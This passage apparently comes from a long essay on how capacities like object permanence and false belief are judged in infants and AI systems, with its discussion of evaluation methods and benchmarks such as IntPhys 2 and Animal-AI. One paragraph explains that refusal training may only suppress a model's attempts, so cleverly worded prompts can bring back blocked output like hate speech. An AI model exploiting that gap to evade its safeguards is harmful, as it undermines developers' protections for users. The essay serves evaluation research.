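None of this establishes that toddlers lack the concept of a false belief. In the two-laboratory study, most first looks may not have been predictions. Suppose that every toddler understood false beliefs perfectly, but only 9% of first looks reflected a prediction and the rest went left or right at random. About 54% of first looks would then be correct (9% plus half of 91%), which matches the study's result for the second film. The expected figure for the final film would also be about 54%. The study had 49 toddlers, but it would have needed close to 1,000 to distinguish 54% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

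Adults can fail these tests too. In the experiment by Wang and Leslie, adults and young children looked to the correct place when the object had left the scene, but neither group did when it had moved to the other box. Adults know that a person who missed the move will search in the wrong place. Either they didn't bother to predict the search, or they predicted it but didn't look to that place. A psychologist who applied the same criterion to both groups would have to conclude that adults lack the concept. Boredom may also contribute. Kampis and colleagues excluded 34% of their toddlers for inattention, compared with 6% in the original study, and wonder whether films from 2006 still hold a toddler's attention.

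The null result from ManyBabies 2 is more informative. In its pilot studies, toddlers anticipated a person's actions when they only had to consider her goal, and adults passed the main test. The method can therefore detect predictions in toddlers and sensitivity to knowledge in adults. It might still miss that sensitivity in toddlers, who have to follow the person, the object and what she has seen at once. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether their toddlers lacked the competence or failed to show it.

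### Covert recognition in adults

The gap between implicit and explicit measures also appears in acquired prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition after brain damage. Some patients learn correct names for faces faster than incorrect ones, and show a change in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, when they see a familiar face. *Understanding covert recognition* (Burton, Young and colleagues, 1991) describes a patient, PH, who could not recognise the faces of people he knew but performed normally on indirect tests.

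One explanation of covert face recognition is that the face system is intact but cut off from awareness, much as the masked-concept reading supposes that a complete concept is cut off from speech. But a single damaged system could produce the same effects. *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property of a lesioned neural network* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) reports that a simple network with damage to its visual part showed covert recognition in three quite different tasks, though it had no separate system for awareness.

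Some patients briefly recover the ability to recognise faces, which supports the damaged-system explanation. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images of famous faces* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) retells the case of PV, who could not name any of eight faces. When researchers told her that all eight people had the same profession, she realised that they were politicians and named seven of them. They were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. Pitcher and colleagues then tested a man they call Herschel. He did not recognise Paul McCartney in any single photograph, but he did when he saw the photographs together and learned that they showed one person. This happened four times over two sessions, with the faces of three different people. More photographs could plausibly help a weakened system recognise a face, but it is hard to see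 how they would restore a severed connection to awareness.

However, a single scale of strength may not explain everything. *Unconscious knowledge* mentions that damage to part of the frontal lobes can produce the opposite pattern, where people recognise faces without the usual skin response. This should not happen if recognition always needs a stronger signal than the skin response does. Since the skin response reflects arousal, it may depend partly on a separate process.

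Herschel could describe every famous person in the experiment when he read their names, so the researchers had separate evidence that he had the knowledge he failed to show when he saw their faces. No infant study has this advantage, because whether a toddler has the knowledge at all is still in dispute.

### When "implicit competence" explains something

Saying that a 3-year-old has an implicit understanding of false belief may mean only that the child looked at the blue cupboard but said "green". In that case, "implicit understanding" describes the mismatch between the look and the answer, so it can't also explain it. To explain the mismatch, assuming that the child has this understanding must let us predict something besides the look that led us to assume it.

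One such prediction is that the same competence should appear in different implicit tests. In prosopagnosia it does, and one damaged network can reproduce several of the effects. The evidence that this holds for false belief is poor, so attributing the competence to infants does not yet explain much. Kaltefleiter and colleagues report that infants' results often fail to correlate across types of test. In one sample, the result even depended on whether the researchers scored the first look or total looking time.

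An account of implicit competence should also predict where that competence will fail. Apperly and Butterfill's account predicts which kinds of belief gaze should not follow. The graded account can make such predictions too, if researchers can strengthen a representation without changing the test, as they did with familiar objects in the dark.

Results from looking tests and from tests of reaching in the dark agree well enough to make "implicit competence" a reasonable hypothesis about infants' understanding of hidden objects. The same hypothesis is premature for false beliefs in the second year of life. Psychologists first need a test in which most toddlers reliably predict what a person with a true belief will do, and change their prediction when her belief is false. Then they can ask what kind of competence explains where toddlers look.

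## Philosophical accounts of having a capacity

Even if psychologists settled every dispute about replication, novelty and motor skill, and knew exactly what the six-month-old does in each test, they could still disagree about whether she has object permanence. This is because they could disagree about what having a capacity consists in. Philosophers have given several answers, which lead to different verdicts on an infant who passes looking tests but doesn't search.

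### Each test defines its own concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it, a view called operationalism. Strictly speaking, length measured with a ruler and length measured with a beam of light are then two concepts. On this view, the six-month-old has one capacity, which we could call looking-permanence, and lacks another, search-permanence. Her results therefore don't conflict, and it makes no sense to ask whether she "really" has object permanence.

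The trouble with operationalism is that no test can be a bad test of anything, because each test defines the concept it measures. Psychologists once concluded that dogs lack object permanence, because dogs often fail when a reward moves out of sight inside a container. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that later research found the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Several other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. An operationalist can't say that these findings corrected a mistake, since the container test measured its own concept and dogs still fail that test.

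Another problem with operationalism is that the towel, button, milk and curtain tests would each define a separate concept, and the agreement between their results would be a coincidence. But the view does encourage researchers to name the test whenever they report that a subject has a capacity, which is a good habit.

### A disposition to succeed

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Many philosophers similarly hold that to have a capacity is to be disposed to succeed reliably in suitable conditions. On this view, a failure counts against the capacity only if the conditions were suitable. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile although it survives a fall. In the same way, if the cloth in a search test keeps an infant from displaying object permanence, she has the capacity despite failing the test.

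Experiments can partly settle whether the cloth keeps infants from showing a capacity they have, as bubble wrap keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Infants reach for objects in the dark, which is evidence that it does, but they do no better with a hidden toy when they need only press a button, which is evidence that it doesn't. Experiments can't settle the whole disagreement, because someone has to decide which conditions are suitable for the test. Many infants qualify at about 6 months if darkness is enough, but not until 8 months or later if they have to cope with ordinary covers.

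Looking-time tests fit this account awkwardly because they give the infant nothing to succeed at. An infant who looks equally long at possible and impossible events hasn't made a mistake. A defender of the account has to treat longer looking as evidence of something that would help the infant succeed at another task.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) describe abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning that one ability can show itself in several ways. To compare awareness in artificial systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images, they recommend a profile with several dimensions instead of a single scale. A profile of the six-month-old would list her result on each kind of test, but we would still have to decide how many she must pass before we say she has the capacity.

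### Use in inference and action

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans set a condition on having concepts, the Generality Constraint. It requires that anyone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is happy can also think that Anna is happy and that Ben is tall. Someone who could only think "Anna is tall" would not have separate concepts of Anna and of being tall.

By Evans's standard, an infant who understands that the box still exists behind the screen should be able to think the same of a toy under a cloth. Her failure to search for the toy suggests that she can't. But the standard concerns what a person can think, and the infant could think that the toy is there without acting on that thought. Her looking also gives some evidence of generality, because she seems to combine the box's position with a fact about solid objects.

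A more demanding version of the account also requires the thought to guide action. Under this version, the six-month-old lacks object permanence, and a 10-month-old who makes the A-not-B error is a doubtful case. This version may be too strict, since it would also count against adults whose gaze fails to follow a belief they understand.

The demand for generality matters for AI because networks may acquire knowledge in pieces. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep learning systems often rely on disconnected components that work locally, because training usually finds patchwork solutions first and does little to unify them once predictions are good enough. If he is right, a strict generality requirement would rule out many capacities in systems that pass most tests for them. Freeborn describes these systems as having fragmented understanding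 rather than no understanding.

### The right mechanism

Another answer is that having a capacity depends on how a subject succeeds. Two infants might look equally long at the impossible event, one because she represents the box and the other because of a simpler process like the one in the habituation model. On this account, only the first infant has even part of object permanence.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy" of inferring that a system which behaves as people do must work as people do. Their main target is Centaur, a language model further trained on over ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. On one standard decision task, Da Pelo and colleagues found that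 other language models matched human choices about as well when given information about the task, without special training on it. If models prepared so differently fit human behaviour about equally well, the fit is poor evidence that any of them works as people do.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the name "mechanistic chauvinism" for the opposite mistake, the tendency to dismiss a model's competence because its strategy differs from ours. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that only looks up memorised sums can't, because it will fail on new ones.

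These positions are more compatible than they sound. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that an aeroplane flies even though it doesn't explain how birds fly. A psychologist who wants to use Centaur to explain human decisions needs evidence that its mechanism is similar to the human one. Someone who wants to know whether a model can add needs only enough evidence about the mechanism to tell whether it will work on sums the model hasn't seen.

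### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, combine a dispositional account with a check on how the model succeeds. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of conditions in which, across many questions, the model's output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. "Trying" is shorthand for the output being best explained this way, and doesn't require the model to have intentions.

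One proposed test checks whether a model's output is directed at a particular task, such as adding. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If its output is directed at adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. If the user had told the model to reply 57 to everything, it would answer the original question correctly but would still say 57 after the change to 24, so its output would not be directed at adding. An evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail this test. On this account, the model has the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions.

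The analysis leaves several choices to the evaluator, such as which conditions to try, and each can change the verdict. A model that gets a problem wrong when it must answer at once may get it right after writing out its reasoning. Harding and Sharadin would say that it can solve the problem, while an evaluator who tried only immediate answers would say that it can't.

The evaluator also has to decide what belongs to the model and what belongs to its conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Everything else, including the prompt and any filter on the output, belongs to the conditions. If a filter blocks all hate speech, the model can still produce it, although the filtered product can't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, build this distinction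 into a scheme for describing evaluations, which records the system's identity separately from its settings, tools and limits on computation.

Testers also choose how reliably a system must succeed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes models that can't do a task from models that do it only on some attempts. The table adapts the paper's invented example, in which two models attempt each of ten tasks four times. The inconsistent model's successes are chosen so that both models have the same pass rate.

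| | Consistent model | Inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Tasks solved at least once | 6 | 9 |
| Tasks solved on every attempt | 6 | 0 |

The inconsistent model can do more tasks than the consistent one if one success is enough, but none if it has to succeed every time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead sets a lower limit, treating a problem as beyond a model when the model's chance of solving it is below about 2.3%. But a model with a 2.3% chance on each of 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. An occasional success may not matter for a tutor, but it could matter a great deal for a system that someone is using to break into a bank's computers. Harding and Sharadin accept that even one success may be a concern for some harmful capabilities.

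The condition about trying is useful when a model refuses requests. Developers often train models further on human preferences, which makes them less likely to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually changes how often a model tries rather than how well it does when it tries, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can bring the behaviour back. They concede that a model that would never try, whatever the prompt, is a problem for their analysis. We would want to say that training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One amendment they consider would require that some action the model is likely to take would lead to success.

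Discarding failures to try creates a different problem when the subjects are infants. 7-month-olds who had learned to press a button without toys later pressed it equally often whether or not there was a toy behind the opaque screen. By Harding and Sharadin's test, those presses were not directed at getting the toy, so an evaluator should discard them. But an infant who thinks the toy no longer exists has no reason to try to get it, so her failure to try may be the best evidence that she lacks object permanence. The rule works for addition, because a model can fail to attempt a sum for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, but it works badly for any capacity that a subject needs in order to make the attempt.

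Finally, the evaluator has to rule out coincidental success. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries by setting aside the battered ones. If the forgeries all happen to be battered, he sorts every vase correctly without being able to recognise a forgery. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model, similarly did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by relying largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

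How far to vary the examples depends on the claim. If Kevin has memorised every vase his employer sells, he can spot forgeries in that shop, but not in general. If two processes give the same answers in all conditions, changing the questions will not distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin accept that an evaluator may then have to examine the model's internal states.

### Competence and performance in machines

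In 2020, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of humans and machines. Harding and Sharadin take up his point that a comparison can be unfair even under identical conditions, because those conditions may limit one system more than another.

Millière and Rathkopf give the example of tests in which people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

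Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the competence. A model may have the competence but fail because the task makes auxiliary demands, such as judging sentences explicitly in a test of grammar. It may also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental network chose the wrong word to complete a sentence about mason jars and glow sticks after a few rounds of internal processing, but chose the right one after more rounds.

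A system may already have a competence that does not show in its performance. Researchers trained a small network on a kind of arithmetic and found that it had developed a general method while its memorised answers were still interfering with its performance on new problems. Their evidence for this hidden competence was the method they identified inside the network, not the network's failures.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models readily use the distinction between competence and performance to explain successes without competence, but seldom consider that a model might fail despite being competent. Critics of infant research have usually made the opposite complaint, that researchers readily explain away failures but seldom consider that an infant might succeed without competence.

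### The charge that competence becomes unfalsifiable

Allen and Bickhard describe how the distinction between competence and performance encouraged researchers to credit infants with knowledge at ever younger ages. A researcher defines what is essential to some knowledge, removes the task's other demands, and tests younger children on the simplified version. If they pass, she credits them with competence, and if they fail, she looks for another performance factor to remove. Allen and Bickhard report that other critics see in this a "natural bias" towards early competence, because only successes count. They also doubt that the simplified task always measures the same competence as the original.

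The same could happen with AI if an evaluator attributes every failure to the prompt and every success to the model, because that evaluator would never find that a model lacks a capacity.

A claim that an auxiliary demand caused a failure needs evidence of its own. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand genuine if it makes performance worse, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. For example, language models did well on analogy puzzles about sequences of letters but worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Defenders of the models blamed counting, because the rearranged puzzles require working out each letter's position. This explanation can be tested. If it is right, the models should also do badly on other tasks that require counting, and they should improve on the puzzles when they have a tool that counts for them.

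*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns this kind of check into a procedure for models that handle images as well as text. It measures success on a task when the model receives no help with the preceding steps, correct results for them, or false results. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 40% of the alphabet puzzles unaided. If it solves 90% when someone supplies the letter positions, counting caused most of its failures. If it solves only 45%, counting explains few of them, and the defenders need another explanation.

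When nobody can supply the missing step, researchers can compare tasks that make different demands. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate several abilities at once, and finds that systems with similar overall scores can have very different abilities. The estimates depend on describing each task's demands correctly. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model, though they warn that information found in a network sometimes contributes little to its behaviour.

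These checks deal with the charge in many cases, but they can't establish that a demand is auxiliary. If an experiment proved that infants leave the cloth alone because their memory of the toy fades, a supporter of the principle-based account would call memory an auxiliary demand and credit the infants with object permanence. Munakata and colleagues would say that a lasting representation of the toy is a large part of object permanence. More data on memory would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what belongs to the capacity.

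### Morgan's Canon

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one would explain it. This rule, known as Morgan's Canon, would favour explaining the behaviour in this case as a response to a change in the scene rather than as a sign of understanding that the box still exists.

The Canon guards only against false attributions, though it is often presented as plain scientific caution. Suppose a simple and a sophisticated explanation fit the results of 100 experiments equally well, and the sophisticated one is true in 30 of them. A psychologist who always prefers the simple explanation makes 30 false denials, while one who always prefers the sophisticated explanation makes 70 false attributions. If the sophisticated explanation is true in 70 of the experiments, the figures are reversed and the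 Canon does worse. We can't tell from the Canon which situation we are in, or which error is worse.

It can also be hard to say which explanation is simpler. Heyes's account of false-belief tests doesn't use the concept of belief, but it may need more assumptions than an account that does.

Millière and Rathkopf prefer the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". This is good advice when another experiment could distinguish between the explanations. When none is available, a researcher can suspend judgement, although treating the Canon as a reason to believe the simpler explanation discourages this. But someone who must decide whether to release an AI system can't always wait, and then the consequences of each error matter more than simplicity.

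### Advice from comparative psychology

Voudouris and colleagues, writing in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, think that AI researchers can learn from a century of arguments about animals. They recommend scrutinizing failures as closely as successes. To avoid underestimating a system, they suggest varying the test systematically to find out what causes a failure. For example, language models have struggled with sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. These models process text in chunks called tokens rather than one digit at a time, and grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve their arithmetic. Failing at such sums therefore doesn't necessarily show that they can't reason about quantities.

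To avoid overestimating a system, researchers should consider how it could pass a test without having the capacity, and design tests that rule out those explanations. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to cues that his owner gave without realising it. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to networks that identify objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but fail after changes too small for a person to notice. They conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features, such as textures.

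A network that fails on images altered to fool it doesn't recognise objects as people do. Whether it can recognise objects at all depends on which images count as suitable conditions. A network that sorts holiday photographs may never be given an altered image, so it may be reliable enough to count as having the capacity. A network that checks luggage for weapons has to work even when people try to deceive it, so the same failures would be good reason to deny that it has the capacity.

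## Object permanence tests given to AI systems

Researchers have given AI systems tests closely modeled on the infant ones, and the results conflict, as they do for infants. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, can tell an impossible video from a possible one in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, a standard set of test items. On a newer benchmark that follows the same principle, it scores 54%, where guessing would score 50%. Three researchers worked on both studies.

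### Prediction error in place of looking time

An infant looks away when she loses interest, but a video model processes every frame it receives, so researchers need another measure of surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used prediction error, the difference between what a model predicts will come next in a video and what does. Munakata and colleagues had earlier used the errors of their small network as a measure of surprise.

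V-JEPA consists mainly of two neural networks. The encoder turns frames of video into lists of numbers that summarise them, and the predictor fills in the numbers for parts of the video that the researchers have blanked out. V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos of sports, cooking and people handling things, and nobody programmed it with rules about objects. The researchers then measured its surprise in five steps:

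1. The encoder reads a few frames of a test film.
2. The predictor predicts the numbers for the frames that follow.
3. The encoder reads the whole clip, including those later frames, and produces the actual numbers for them.
4. The researchers add up the differences between the predicted numbers (p) and the actual ones (a), ignoring plus and minus signs: surprise = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + … + |pₙ − aₙ|.
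5. They move two frames forward and repeat. The film's score is either its average surprise or its highest.

Suppose three numbers summarise what happens when a screen drops, and the first is high if a ball is there. The model predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Its surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. If the ball is there, the actual numbers are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and the surprise is 0.2. If the ball has vanished, they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the surprise is 0.9. The model gets the pair of films right if its surprise is higher for the one in which the ball vanishes.

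Real differences in surprise are much smaller. For the permanence films in IntPhys, the benchmark on which V-JEPA scored 98%, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible films and 0.56 for possible ones. Surprise varied more between scenes than between the two versions of a scene. The test works because it compares each impossible film with a possible one that is identical except for the violation. When the researchers judged films one at a time, a film's highest surprise worked better than its average, because the highest depends less on how hard the rest of the scene is to predict.

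V-JEPA scored 66% on a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. These scores cover several physical principles. For object permanence alone, Garrido and colleagues tested five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA and 20 untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Trained V-JEPA, permanence | Untrained networks, permanence |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
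| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

An untrained network has learned nothing, so if it reliably scores above 50%, the films must contain a cue to the correct answer. On one other GRASP property, untrained networks reached 58%. Testing untrained networks is a strong control, and infant researchers have no equivalent because they can't test a baby who has never seen anything.

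Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without innate knowledge of objects. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. But it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video during training, repeating those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The result shows that a general learning process can be enough to pass this test, but it provides little evidence about how infants come to pass theirs.

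On a separate set of IntPhys films, V-JEPA scored as high as adults or higher on every property. Adults have object permanence, so their mistakes on the permanence films must have another cause, such as inattention. A higher score than theirs therefore doesn't show a better understanding of hidden objects.

### Different models, different formats

Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts the pixels of missing parts of a video instead of a summary of them. Its scores were barely above those of untrained networks. The researchers measured surprise the same way for both models, so the comparison with V-JEPA is fairly direct, although the models had different training data. A pixel-predicting model may correctly predict that the ball will be there, but the error from one missing ball can be small compared with the errors from shadows and textures.

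The comparison with multimodal language models, which take in images or video as well as text, is less fair. These models produce only text, so the researchers showed them both films and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than chance. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, for example by answering that both films were plausible, and the researchers counted these responses as errors.

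V-JEPA therefore took something like a looking test, while Gemini had to answer in words. A six-month-old would also fail if she had to say which film was impossible. Garrido and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking the probability Qwen2-VL assigned to each answer. The probabilities were usually close to equal, so the model was not narrowly missing the right choice. It could still have represented the violation without using it to answer.

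### A harder set of films

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. It has 1,416 films, including 1,012 in the main set and 344 in a held-out set whose answers the researchers keep private.

The films come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or continues straight. Changing course is possible only with the obstacle, and continuing straight is possible only without it. Each movement appears once in a possible film and once in an impossible one, so a model can't pass just by giving one movement a higher surprise score than the other. This removes the problem critics raised about the drawbridge experiment, where the impossible event always contained more motion.

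| System | Measure | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Surprise | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Surprise | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Surprise | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Question | 55.81% | 52.27% | 52.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| Adults | Rating | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

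Permanence was the easiest principle for adults, who scored 100% with a fixed camera and 99.26% with a moving one. V-JEPA scored 63.46% and 67.65%. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result for each group of films, which raises the scores. A model that guessed on 100 films would average 50%, but its best score in 12 independent runs would typically be about 58%. V-JEPA's permanence scores are higher than that, so the model may have some real ability, though much less than the 98% score suggested.

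V-JEPA may have done worse on the new films because its memory is short. In the original IntPhys test, each window of film, including the part to predict, lasted just over two seconds. If a screen hides a ball for four seconds, none of the frames the model can use when the screen drops shows the ball, so its absence should be no more surprising than its presence. Bordes and colleagues adapted the method to longer films but still consider memory a likely cause. Whether such a model lacks object permanence or only has a short memory is the same question researchers dispute about infants, except that they know exactly how long the model's window is.

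Most of the language models did worse when they received more frames of each film. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it could answer "yes" or "no" than when it had to answer with a 1 or a 0, and one version of Qwen couldn't follow the instruction to answer with a digit. The researchers also made three copies of some scenes that looked identical to people but differed slightly in details such as the clouds, and models sometimes gave different answers for different copies. An evaluator who used only one prompt and one copy could easily mistake these effects for a difference in understanding.

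### Questions about hidden objects

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested object permanence entirely through questions. They gave 230 models a benchmark of 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, using 11 different prompts. In a typical permanence question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model must say where the ball is.

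People answered 88.10% of the permanence questions correctly. InternVL3-78B scored 74.14%, the highest of the models that Li and colleagues list. OpenAI's o1 scored 57.03%, GPT-4o scored 52.86%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.43%. A model that guessed would be right half of the time with two cups and a third of the time with three. GPT-4o scored about 97% on questions about tool use, which children master much later than object permanence. Li and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that such models lack the core knowledge that supports later abilities in people.

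The permanence questions are poor evidence for that conclusion. A model may choose the wrong cup because it lost track of the cups, as people often do when a street performer shuffles them quickly, and not because it lacks object permanence. The adults' errors support this explanation, since they got 12% of the answers wrong and nobody thinks they lack the concept. To separate permanence from tracking, Li and colleagues would need to repeat the same shuffles with transparent cups. If a model did equally badly when it could see the ball, hiding the ball would not be the cause of its errors.

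Telling models which concept a question was about raised average accuracy across the benchmark by more than 6%. Most other prompts, including an instruction to think step by step, didn't help. This suggests that the models sometimes had relevant knowledge but didn't use it unless prompted.

Li and colleagues were equally concerned that models might succeed without understanding. They took 45 questions across the benchmark and changed the pictures or films so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that relies on a scene looking familiar should get the original right and the altered version wrong. Several models showed this pattern, including GPT-4o, which did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. This is good evidence that these models use shortcuts on the benchmark as a whole. It is weaker evidence about object permanence, because if the 45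 questions were spread evenly over the 12 abilities, fewer than four would test it.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't tell us how well current ones would do.

### Search in a virtual arena

Cloths and cups have a counterpart in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena in which a program controls an agent that moves around looking for rewards. Researchers designed it for tests that psychologists use with animals. Working in this arena, they built O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object permanence tests with a name that alludes to Piaget. The full battery has over 13,000 tasks that require object permanence, and many more that serve as controls. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* uses 2,188 tasks, including three types of permanence test:

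- In the cup task, a green ball drops behind one of three barriers. The agent reaches each barrier by a ramp that it can't climb back up, so it has only one choice.
- In the grid task, the ball drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- In the chick task, adapted from an experiment with day-old chicks, the ball rolls away and the lights go out. While it is dark, something deflects the ball to one side. When the lights come back on, the ball is out of sight, and only one side has a barrier that could hide it.

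In the control tasks, the barriers are transparent or absent, or the holes are too shallow to hide the ball. The agent can see the ball but still has to steer, climb ramps and avoid pools of lava. Munakata and colleagues likewise used transparent screens to keep the object visible without removing the task's other demands.

### Estimating a capacity from passes and failures

An agent that fails the cup task may lack object permanence, or it may be unable to climb a ramp. Bayesian triangulation compares such explanations by how probable each makes the whole pattern of results.

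In this simplified example with invented figures, an agent has one of three profiles, which we consider equally likely at first. It fails a task with a hidden ball, then passes the same task when the ball is visible.

| Profile | Chance of passing, hidden ball | Chance of passing, visible ball | Probability after the failure | Probability after the failure and the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has permanence and can climb ramps | 90% | 90% | 6% | 11% |
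| Lacks permanence but can climb ramps | 33% | 90% | 43% | 71% |
| Has permanence but climbs ramps badly | 20% | 20% | 51% | 19% |

After the failure alone, poor climbing is the most likely explanation. The pass makes it much less likely, because an agent that climbs badly would usually fail both tasks. We calculate the last column by multiplying each profile's chance of failing the first task by its chance of passing the second, then dividing by the total for all three profiles. For the second profile, the product is 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.60, out of a total of 0.85.

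The real method estimates seven abilities at once, along with any preference for left or right and how random the agent's behaviour is. It assumes that the chance of meeting a demand is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand)), which is 50% when ability and demand are equal. An agent with a memory of 2 seconds has a 73% chance of remembering a ball hidden for 1 second, but a 12% chance if the ball is hidden for 4 seconds. The method multiplies the chances for permanence, navigation and vision, because good eyesight can't make up for a failure to climb the ramp. A computer program finds the abilities that best fit all the agent's results.

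This method needs results from only one subject, unlike most methods for measuring human abilities. But the researchers have to decide in advance what each task demands. For object permanence, they calculate the demand by multiplying the number of hiding places by the time the ball is out of sight. If an agent gets worse as the number of hiding places rises, the researchers may conclude that its object permanence is weak, even if it is only bad at searching.

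### Agents built to have, lack or fake permanence

To check the method, the researchers needed agents whose abilities they already knew, so they split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and simulated their results. Some had object permanence but also a particular weakness, such as poor eyesight or a tendency to fall into lava. Some failed almost everything, some succeeded only in certain types of task, and two behaved as if they had object permanence but did not. Team B saw only the results and had to work out each agent's abilities and weaknesses.

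Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise capable agent. The estimates also predicted results on new tasks better than an agent's overall pass rate did, particularly when that rate was neither very high nor very low.

But Team B did not detect either fake. These agents went to where the ball was last visible, and passed 99% and 94% of the tasks. The method gave them about the same permanence score as a perfect agent. Only the chick task would have exposed them, because the ball moves in the dark. Just 36 of the 2,188 tasks were permanence tests of that type, so hundreds of successes on other tasks outweighed the few failures on these. The researchers suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else.

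It is debatable whether these agents were faking. The rule they followed is enough to pass Piaget's test of visible displacements, so by that criterion they have object permanence. They lack it only if the criterion also requires success with invisible displacements. Team A knew everything about how the agents worked, but it still had to choose a definition before calling them fakes.

The method also underestimated one agent's object permanence. The agent had reliable permanence in cup tasks but passed only 10% of the other types. Team B's model did not include the type of task, so the agent's failures on the other types counted as evidence that it lacked permanence. The typical error in the estimate of permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose strengths and weaknesses were all included in the model. Triangulation can therefore separate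 the explanations that a researcher has thought of, but it can't suggest others. The agents were also only simulated records of passes and failures, and a real agent may not follow the assumed formulas as closely.

### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control an Animal-AI agent in 40 tasks that 59 children aged 6 to 10 had already done. The tasks came from ten levels, and the eighth tested object permanence and working memory by hiding rewards behind obstacles.

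The models could complete some tasks in the first two levels, which involve finding visible rewards and choosing between them. They succeeded only occasionally on the permanence level, where the children did much better. But the models already had trouble at the third level, where they had to get around fixed obstacles. If a model can't reliably get around a wall, we can't infer anything about object permanence from its failure to find a reward behind one.

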